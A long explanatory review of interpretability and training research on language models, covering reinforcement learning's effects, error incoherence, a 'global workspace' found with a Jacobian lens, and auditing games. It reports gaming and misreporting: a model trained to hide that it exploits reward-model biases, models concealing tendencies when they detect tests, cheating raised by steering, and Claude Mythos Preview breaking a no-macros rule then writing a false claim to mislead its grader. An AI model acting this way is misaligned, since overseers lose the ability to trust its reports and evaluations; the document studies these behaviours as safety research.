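Recovery averaged 76% across four models trained by reinforcement learning, although the researchers added a vector at only about 5–12% of tokens. Replacing the trained vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model. Recovery averaged only 11% for models that had learned by imitating another model's reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use its existing skills, while imitation gives it new skills.

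However, choosing when to use a skill may be the hard part. Suppose the base model makes an algebra mistake, and the reasoning model detects it and triggers the vector for going back. The hybrid then relies on the reasoning model both to detect the mistake and to time the correction. The experiment is good evidence that the base model can carry out each step, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning added little.

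One model learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and its average recovery was only about 20%. Developers often combine the two methods, so this model may be a better guide to commercial agents than models trained by reinforcement learning alone.

Other studies of maths training also find that it refines existing abilities more than it creates new ones. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning selected and improved reasoning patterns from pretraining but did not produce new ones. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a model's representations changed mostly in its late layers. Training mainly made a few formatting tokens more common, such as those that separate the steps of a solution.

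### How many weights change?

Reinforcement learning also appears to leave most of a model's weights unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that about 5–30% of the weights had changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model, 14% had changed. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, changed 85–94%. When the researchers repeated the reinforcement learning but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got an almost identical model.

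Using a stricter measure of change, *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that between 36% and 92% of weights stayed the same under reinforcement learning. Rounding explains part of this. Models usually store weights in a compact format called bfloat16, which may round away changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. For example, a weight of 0.5 would have to change by about 0.002. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) shows that the gradients in reinforcement learning reach most weights, but the learning rates are so low that most updates are too small to register.

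The number of changed weights is poor evidence of how much of the model's organisation has changed. Changing at most 1% of its weights was enough to make the agent in the game Craftax pursue a different reward. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changes they measured were spread across almost every layer, which isn't evidence for a separate part that holds a goal.

Different training runs may not make the same changes to a model. Mukherjee and colleagues compared runs with two random seeds and found that about 60% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. But *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared two models trained on the same task and found that their updates pointed in almost unrelated directions. Both results can be true because two runs can change the same weights by unrelated amounts. Researchers who find a new mechanism in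 one model might therefore have to search for it again in the next.

### Do a model's mistakes have a common aim?

If an agent pursued a wrong goal, one might expect its mistakes to have something in common. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistent models' mistakes are. They usually ran each task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

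Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one. Variance measures how much the results differ from each other. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error.

Suppose an agent should stop at position 0 on a line. If it stops at 3 on one attempt and 5 on another, its average is 4, so bias² is 16 and the variance is 1. Its error-incoherence is 1/17, or about 6%. If it stops at −1 and then at 1, its average is 0, so all its error is variance and its error-incoherence is 100%.

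Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. This could be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were still much more incoherent.

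An unusually long attempt may be a sign that the model has gone wrong, rather than the cause of its incoherence. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in all of them except Sonnet 4.

The effect of size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors overall. On easy questions their remaining errors were also more consistent, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser stepping towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they seem to have learned the right target before they could reach it reliably.

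Hägele and colleagues infer that the failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that their measure of incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, does not measure danger. By this definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost completely incoherent, but its small bias might still matter. A rock is perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. Sohl-Dickstein, the study's senior author, replied that a model with so little bias would put people in a much better position, and that he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments.

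His reply is reasonable if bias captures every harmful tendency, but bias may not. A model with the goal of hiding its abilities could deliberately fail a test by choosing a different wrong answer each time. Much of its error would then count as variance, even though its goal never changed. A route planner with a clear goal and an unreliable map would also make inconsistent mistakes.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that high variance can have several causes, which need different remedies. According to *From drift to hot mess failures*, the hot mess study's author has since suggested a narrower, more accurate name for the measure, something like "cross-sample error-consistency". The study is useful evidence that long tasks make models less reliable, but it can't show whether models have goals.

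It also used tasks where the researchers believed the training reward matched what developers wanted. The researchers acknowledge that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as models improve.

### From older models to long-running agents

Most of this evidence comes from models that are smaller or older than the agents of late 2026, and some of it should apply to these agents better than the rest. Emergent misalignment has the widest support, since it appears in several model families, at many sizes, and after both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Newer agents are also pretrained on human text, so they probably still draw on characters from it. But work on the internal directions often uses small models. For example, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, an audit from November 2026, tested models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

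The finding that reinforcement learning adds few new skills is less likely to apply to current agents. The reconstruction experiments used maths problems and models with at most 32 billion parameters, while developers now train agents for much longer and on more varied tasks. Marks and colleagues expect heavier post-training to create more opportunities for goals that don't belong to any character. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they had the impression that the character account was still at least as useful, but they did not measure this.

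*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) suggests a way that prolonged training might matter. In a puzzle game, small models learned to change their decisions at the right time only if doing so had already succeeded often enough during training. Training therefore favours existing skills at first. But each improvement lets a model reach situations in which other actions can succeed, so a long series of small improvements could make it very different from its base model. The Sokoban agent's planner seems to have developed in much this way.

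*Reach or Solve?* (2026) points out that when an agent acts in a changing environment, its early actions determine which situations it meets later. Training could therefore improve its results by leading it into easier situations or by teaching it to handle hard ones better. To tell these apart, researchers can save the environment partway through a task and have the agents from before and after reinforcement learning continue from the same point. They could also suppress the Assistant's persona features in both agents during this comparison, to test whether the trained agent still pursues its task without that persona.

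## Do human mental faculties correspond to parts of a model?

People who treat a language model as a character tend to describe it as they describe each other, by what it believes, wants and feels. Such descriptions can predict its behaviour well even if nothing inside the network corresponds to any particular belief or feeling. Philosophers were debating this issue decades before conversational language models existed.

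### Sixteen propositions in one network

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon describe Alice, who has two reasons to go to her office. She wants to send some email and believes she can do so there, and she wants to talk to her research assistant and believes the assistant will be there. In everyday psychology, it makes sense to say that she went because of the email and that her belief about the assistant played no part. She could also lose that belief and still know that she can send email from the office. Everyday psychology therefore treats beliefs as separate items that can be active, or disappear, one at a time.

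Ramsey, Stich and Garon then trained a network with 16 inputs, four hidden neurons and one output to judge 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur" (true) and "fish have legs" (false). The same few weights stored all 16, so they could find no part that stored only the belief that dogs have fur. When they trained another network on the same propositions plus "fish have eggs", its weights differed throughout from the first network's. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people don't have beliefs in the everyday sense.

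Andy Clark and other philosophers replied that the weights were the wrong place to look. Even when each weight helps store many beliefs, the patterns of activation can be distinct. Similarly, two neurons in a maze agent can each respond to both the reward and the wall, while the network represents the two separately along other directions. Others argued that two beliefs could share every weight and still have different effects, which an experiment could distinguish. These are good replies to the claim that such a network can't have separate beliefs, but they don't show that any network does. To show that, somebody has to find the patterns and change one without disturbing the rest.

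*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) turns this into a research programme. A propositional attitude is a relation to a proposition, such as believing, wanting or supposing that it is hot outside. Chalmers distinguishes currently active attitudes, which a network would hold in its activations, from standing ones, which it would hold in its weights. The question of which belief moved Alice concerns activations, while the question of whether she could lose one belief and keep the other concerns weights. Methods that split up weights, such as parameter decomposition, are the natural way to study standing beliefs, but so far they have produced simple mechanisms, not propositions.

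Chalmers's long-term goal is thought logging, a running record of an AI system's most relevant attitudes. A list of active concepts would not be enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". And if it represents that a war has broken out, it might believe this, want it or be supposing it for the sake of argument. He allows that "belief" and "desire" may be too crude for AI and that researchers may have to replace them with more precise categories.

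### Words a model is disposed to write

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, makes the most detailed case for a human-like faculty in a language model. The faculty is conscious access, the availability of information for speech and reasoning. According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel without awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all these processes, and people can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it. This is a claim about how information is used, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

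They looked for the workspace by looking for representations that Claude could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in one layer's activations would affect what the model writes, now or later:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_layer,t.

Here h_layer,t is the residual stream at the chosen layer and token t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the last layer and at the same token or a later one, t′. The average covers many positions in 1,000 passages of text. To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by J and apply the model's own final step, which turns activations into a score for every token:

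lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where W is the matrix that the model uses for this step. The result is a ranked list of words.

The averaging matters most. Suppose moving along one direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in every passage, while moving along another raises it by 4 in half of the passages and lowers it by 4 in the rest. The average effects are 2 and 0, so the lens detects only the first direction, although the second has a larger effect in every passage. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer, stay steady over later tokens and agree across contexts.

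The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction. There are more tokens than dimensions, so one could build almost any activation from enough of these directions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that a few directions, usually no more than 25, can produce when added together in positive amounts. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

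To test what this part does, they swap two concepts. If an activation has a coordinate of 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", they change these to 1 and 5 and leave everything perpendicular to the two directions unchanged.

### Five properties of a workspace

Gurnee and colleagues tested models, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5, for five properties that psychologists associate with conscious access. One is that the model can report what is in the workspace. When they asked it to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" was near the top of the lens's list just before the answer. After they replaced "soccer" with "rugby", the model answered "rugby".

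The method nearly guarantees this result, because the lens finds directions that make the model produce words. So they also calculated a direction for each concept without the lens, from the model's activations just before it answered a "Tell me about" prompt naming that concept. They split each direction into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and a part outside it. With both parts scaled to the same size, swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the other part.

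The model also has some control over what appears in the lens. When it was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out an unrelated sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared. When it was told to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers. A concept appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it than when the model was told to think about it, but more often than when the concept wasn't mentioned. People who try not to think of a white bear also find it hard to keep the thought out of their minds.

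The tests of silent reasoning are more informative, because a method that looks for words the model can report would not necessarily find the steps of a calculation. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers 8 without writing "spider". Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model changed the answer to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, a swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

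Swapping the intermediate word, "spider", took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, "eight". This suggests that the effect doesn't arise just because the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "eight", since both swaps should then take effect at the same depth. The researchers also repeated the split with directions they had found without the lens. The J-space part changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions, and the rest changed it in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when they held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, so most of that effect also seems to pass through the J-space.

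A workspace should also make one representation available for many purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Swaps of countries worked best and swaps of number words worst, mainly because the number words were only weakly present before the swap. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a form that does not match single words.

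The last property is selectivity, which means that routine processing should bypass the workspace. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was readable with the lens during all of these tasks, so readability did not determine whether the model used it.

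The result was even clearer for line lengths. Claude tracks how many characters are in a line so that it can break the next one in the right place. When it was only continuing a text, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked it for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

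### What survives without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten most active lens directions at every token, across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to write, so that the removal would impair its reasoning rather than its ability to produce words. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model did almost as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage. Its translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

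This is a real dissociation, but the line between automatic and flexible tasks partly describes the results. The researchers suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, and say they can't predict which tasks will need it. They give one-step recall of facts as an example of automatic processing, yet performance also fell on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

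Some decisions also do not depend on the J-space. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) replaced activations at the point where Llama 3.1 8B was deciding whether to accept something. Replacing the whole activation, or only the part outside the J-space, reduced the model's acceptance rate from 0.467 to zero. Replacing only the J-space part left the rate between 0.450 and 0.467. In that model, the information that determined the decision was outside what the lens could find.

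Other researchers have reproduced some of the Claude results in open models. Neel Nanda's team tried the lens on Qwen3.6-27B and reported the results in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of invited responses. Swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported. The multilingual tests worked well, but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of mistakes or because the model is weaker. In two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so these questions could not show that Qwen uses that step. Nanda still finds the evidence for some kind of working memory in Claude overwhelming.

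Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, ran the tests on the same Qwen model and on two models that pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. They found a workspace in both looped models, but the human idea of a reportable thought covered two abilities, and one model, Huginn, showed only one of them. It could put concepts it had computed itself into words 98% of the time, but it failed in all 97 attempts to report a concept the researchers had injected.

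The lens can also identify only single-token concepts. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses the lens to build directions for longer expressions. In five open models, swapping these directions made the model favour the new answer in 28–61% of trials. Some of the failures in the original study may therefore come from the lens's vocabulary rather than the model.

### The Assistant's reactions

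The J-space already exists in the base model, before post-training gives Claude its character. Post-training changes whose reactions appear in it. In one test, a user mentions having taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain has gone. While the post-trained model was still reading this message, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". In the base model, the lens showed "pain", "now" and "feels" at the same point, whatever the dose.

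This fits the view that post-training refines one of the characters a model learned to simulate. A more mundane explanation, which Gurnee and colleagues mention, is that a post-trained model no longer has to predict what the user will write next, so it can use those activations to prepare its reply.

Some of the new contents look like self-monitoring. The researchers told both models not to think about a concept while copying a sentence, and both usually failed. In the post-trained model, "damn" appeared in the lens in 82% of trials and words beginning with "fail" in 93%, compared with 30% and 17% in the base model. None of these words appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. But the researchers did not show that the failure caused the words to appear. The instruction alone might have caused them, since people often swear when they try to suppress a thought, and the models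 were trained on text that describes this.

If Claude reasons with representations of what it might say, then changing what it would say if asked should change how it behaves when nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with what they call counterfactual reflection training:

1. They stopped Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks and added a question such as whether there were principles it should be thinking about.
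2. They had the model write an answer while it could see principles from Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave.
3. They removed the principles and trained the model to give that answer, without training it on anything it did in the task itself.

In the evaluations, nobody asked the model to reflect. In one set of tests, the model took the role of an agent that had failed to find a software bug, had made one up, and was then asked for a progress report. Its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 (a full confession) to 1 (an outright lie). In another set, where the model had hidden instructions to deceive users, its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

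Words such as "honestly" and "ethical" had become more active in the J-space. Removing 176 directions of this kind raised the trained model's score on the made-up bugs from 0.07 to 0.22, and left the untrained model's at 0.25. In the deception tests, a similar removal raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but also raised the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48. Nanda regards the training as weak evidence for the workspace, because other theories could have suggested it too. For instance, if a model learns something about its character from every training example, training it to write honest reflections should make it more honest in general. The removal experiment on made-up bugs is harder to explain in other ways, because it links the improvement to particular words that the model never wrote.

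### How much of the brain theory carries over?

Gurnee and colleagues concede that Claude lacks much of what the theory describes. They found no separate, specialised modules for a workspace to connect. In the brain, signals circulate between regions and can sustain a thought, but in one pass through a transformer, signals only move forward. Attention also gives Claude access to everything computed in earlier layers at earlier tokens, whereas human working memory fades within seconds. The J-space consists of words, while people can also be conscious of images and sensations. The base model has a workspace but no stable self, a separation that is hard to find in people.

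The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the modern form of the theory, contributed to the commentary. They call the finding a landmark because it gives researchers a mechanistic version of the theory to test. They find it most interesting that the workspace emerged in training without anyone designing it. They add three differences to the list: Claude has no body, it has no lasting memory of its conversations, and its J-space shares neurons with everything else, whereas they expect the brain to have dedicated workspace neurons.

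Most usefully, they asked for tests that the theory predicts Claude should pass. In people, a stimulus at the threshold of awareness either enters the workspace fully or fades away, an effect they call ignition. Gurnee and colleagues looked for this by feeding Claude blends of two countries' names. In early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, they jumped to one country or the other. The jump also appeared in a measurement that didn't use the lens. However, earlier work that Gurnee and colleagues cite had found sharp boundaries of this kind in the middle layers of language models, so the jump could be expected even without a workspace.

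A less obvious prediction came from conditioning experiments. People can learn to associate two overlapping stimuli without being aware of the connection, but seem to need awareness when the stimuli are separated by a second or two. The equivalent test for Claude used a list in which the first word determined the last. In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space impaired the model's predictions when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent. If this holds up, it is the best reason to keep the human label, because researchers would have had little reason to look for this pattern without the theory.

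The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks the label adds nothing. He argues in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* that the study reduces the theory to reportability and then finds reportability. He also points to an early analysis of open models that doesn't show the sharp division into early, workspace and late layers reported for Sonnet 4.5. Nanda's team saw a less sharp version of this division in Qwen.

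His objection works well against some of the evidence. Claude's next layer amplifies lens directions about ten times as much as random ones, which Gurnee and colleagues interpret as broadcasting. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) adds that in places about a hundred times as many components connect to lens directions as to ordinary patterns. But Ostrow and colleagues show that this lens favours directions with growing effects, so it would tend to pick out well-connected directions anyway. The objection works less well against the Spanish passage, where the same reportable word affected some answers but not others.

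In another commentary, the consciousness researchers Butlin, Shiller and colleagues distinguish three claims that the word "workspace" combines. The first is that Claude has a set of representations that it can report and reason with. The second is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The third is that this stream connects specialised modules, as the theory says. They consider the evidence strong for the first claim, suggestive for the second and lacking for the third. They remain highly uncertain about subjective experience.

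The set of representations is a partial answer to Ramsey, Stich and Garon. "Spider" can be active while other concepts are not, and researchers can replace it and predict the effect. But "spider" is a concept, not a belief. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens treats the workspace as a bag of concepts, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them, or whether it believes a connection or is only considering it.

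### Language areas and emotions

The workspace is one of several human faculties that researchers have looked for in language models. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a method neuroscientists use to find the language areas of a person's brain. They recorded how each unit in a model responded to sentences and to strings of made-up words, and selected the units whose responses differed most. Disabling these units severely damaged the models' performance on language tasks, whereas disabling randomly chosen units did not. This is stronger evidence than the selection itself, since some units would rank highest in any network.

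That comparison shows the units are important, but not that they are specialised. Han and colleagues' experiments are better evidence of specialisation, because disturbing the language neurons they identified left reasoning almost intact. Language may divide further, since GPT-2 XL represents syntax and semantics in separate subspaces.

The selected units matched recordings from people's language areas better than random units did, as one would expect from the human label. Human faculties were a less successful guide to how models are organised in general. When AlKhamissi and colleagues used similar comparisons to look for counterparts to the brain's networks for demanding reasoning and for understanding other people, they found specialised units in some models but not in others.

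Emotions are a harder case. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt emotions from a prepared list, then calculated a direction for each emotion from the model's activations on the stories. As with the language units, the researchers had chosen what to look for, so finding these directions leaves open whether they affect what the model does.

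Steering along these directions changed which activities the model preferred and how often it cheated on tasks. Making the "desperate" direction more active led to more cheating, as one might guess from how desperate people behave, so the human label is useful for prediction. The evidence that each direction is specialised is weaker, because steering adds a representation and doesn't show which abilities would survive without it. A model that has learned from human writing how desperate characters act could also show the same effects without having anything like the bodily side of human emotion, which Butlin and colleagues consider important.

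The same directions are active whether the emotion belongs to the user, someone in a story or the Assistant. Similarly, when Gurnee and colleagues suppressed part of the J-space, Claude's language became flat and mechanical both when it described its own experience and when it described a person waiting by the phone for bad news. We therefore can't tell from a reading of "desperate" alone who is desperate, or from a reading of "kill" and "humans" whether the model wants humans to be killed.

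## Can interpretability show what a language model is aiming at?

Someone checking a language model before release needs to know what it is trying to bring about, and whether it would behave the same way when nobody was checking. How much they could learn by looking inside the model depends on how it is organised.

If one part of the model held an explicit objective, researchers could read it there, then change it and check whether the model's behaviour changed across situations. If contextual heuristics drive the model, no single part holds an objective to read, and researchers would have to survey many situations. If a harmful tendency appears in one situation in 1,000, testing 1,000 random situations would miss it about 37% of the time, and researchers would need about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

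*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a shared workspace in Claude. A workspace like this would give a mixture of the two. Reading it could reveal aims that the model reasons about, but not habits that bypass it.

### A model with a planted aim

Interpretability methods are hard to test on ordinary models because nobody knows what those models are aiming at. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden aim, and auditors then try to discover it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and other researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku for such a game. Its hidden aim was to exploit the biases of reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning.

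The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

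An auditor who notices that the model put chocolate in an omelette recipe has found a quirk. To win, the auditor must also find the root cause, which is that the model knows its quirks exploit errors in reward models.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that earlier successes at this task depended on the training data. In one earlier experiment, AI agents succeeded when they had a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on data without those documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for the incriminating text, which would be little help in finding an aim that no document describes.

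### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences, which they call a natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recover the activation, producing ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h, and the researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

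FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. If the activations' average squared distance from h̄ is 10 and the reconstruction's average squared error is 3, the FVE is 0.7. The finished tools reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two networks could have developed a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained them on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Paraphrasing the resulting descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

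The descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a passage's general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, because reading the passage can't confirm a claim about the model's intentions.

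An intervention can be a better check. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations at that token. This made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did.

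This is close to a good test of aims, because changing the model's beliefs about what was rewarded also changed what it did. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### What the auditors found

For the auditing game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on generic text that did not include the invented documents. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the model and use different combinations of tools.

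Agents with the natural language autoencoder could find the root cause without any training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions of this as one of the "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help. It had a latent for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general.

Agents that could run a simple text search on only the pretraining data found the invented paper almost immediately, and the natural language autoencoder gave them no further advantage. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they assumed that the problem came from post-training and looked mainly there. The autoencoder also didn't significantly increase the number of quirks that agents found. It was mostly useful for connecting a quirk to its cause.

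The verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so it also contained some information about the invented paper. It might have connected chocolate with reward models by itself, even if the activation encoded only chocolate. But verbalisers trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases without mentioning reward models. This counts against the explanation, because a verbaliser that supplied the connection itself should have done so at either layer.

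A report could also win the game without showing what the model aims at, as long as it established that the model had learned about its biases as a documented phenomenon. But a model could have learned that reward models favour chocolate and still add chocolate out of habit. An auditor could distinguish habit from aiming for high scores by checking whether the model acts on the five preferences it wasn't trained to act on. A model aiming for high scores would have a reason to act on them, while a model with 47 separate habits would not.

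### Signs of intentions and suspicions

The Jacobian lens, which lists words a model is disposed to write, gives much shorter readings. Gurnee and colleagues used it on two models researchers had trained to misbehave. In one that catered to the biases of reward models, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In the other, which tended to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick".

An auditor could use these words to decide where to look, but "secretly" and "trick" might also appear if the model were reviewing someone else's malicious code. To show that the words reflect the model's own intentions, researchers would have to suppress them and check whether the model stopped writing malicious code.

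The lens also sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional" during safety tests, which suggests that the model recognised them as tests. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes revealed malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed. A purely behavioural test would have missed them. Removing the representations may have made the model treat the tests as real, but it may also have impaired the model's general ability to recognise fiction.

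Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to look for the same suspicion. They took descriptions of 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and flagged the whole transcript if any description mentioned a test. This flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its responses.

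A rate just above 5% would be weak evidence when ordinary transcripts reach 4%. The researchers' interventions give better evidence because they changed the rate as expected. Steering the model towards thinking it was in a test raised the rate, and steering it the other way lowered it. Making the prompts more realistic usually lowered it too.

However, the method can miss a suspicion even when the model states it. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the autoencoder detected the model's suspicion that it was being tested less often than the model wrote it down. If such a remark takes up 1% of a response, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss it about 60% of the time. Sampling doesn't fully explain the misses, because descriptions of tokens right next to the remark didn't mention a test either.

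The researchers give two reasons to prefer their tool to asking the model afterwards whether it thought it was in a test, though asking would take much less work. When asked, the model can connect clues it hadn't connected earlier, and a deceptive model may lie. These are good reasons to expect an internal tool to do better, but they don't show how much better it does.

The researchers also trained versions of the verbaliser to answer specific questions about activations, but rewording a question changed the scores by up to about 10%. When they asked why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one version invented an explanation about memorable brand names. An open-ended description is less likely to include this kind of invention, because there is no question to suggest an answer.

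### From planted aims to ordinary models

The planted aim was probably easier to find than one that develops in ordinary training. The invented documents gave the model a concept with a name and an explanation before it learned any of the behaviour. Some descriptions even mentioned the Oxford study in response to general prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?" An aim that developed through millions of small updates might have no name and consist of several tendencies that happen to favour the same outcome.

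The auditors also knew there was something to find, because they were told to identify the root cause of the model's misalignment. An auditor of an ordinary model has to decide whether there is a problem. To estimate how often auditors raise false alarms, researchers would have to give auditors a mix of altered and unaltered models without telling them which were which.

Auditing games measure how often an audit detects planted aims, but developers need to know how often it detects natural ones. The difference matters a lot when an audit finds nothing. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous aim, and an audit that never raises false alarms would detect 80% of such aims. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. If the audit detects 80% of planted aims but only 20% of natural ones, the chance falls only to about 4%.

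Finding one aim doesn't rule out others either. An auditor who discovers that a model is exploiting reward models might stop looking, even though the model could also have learned to resist oversight in a few situations.

Interpretability has had some success with behaviour that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it began its answer, and before any plausible clue in the prompt. This led them to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

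Their tool also suggested a motive when another model, Claude Mythos Preview, disobeyed an instruction not to use macros in a task. The model also added a line to its code stating that it hadn't used one. According to the autoencoder's descriptions, the model was thinking about how to mislead whatever would grade its work, but its written reasoning didn't mention this. The false line makes this reading plausible. An auditor would have had much less evidence to check it against if the model had simply done the work badly.

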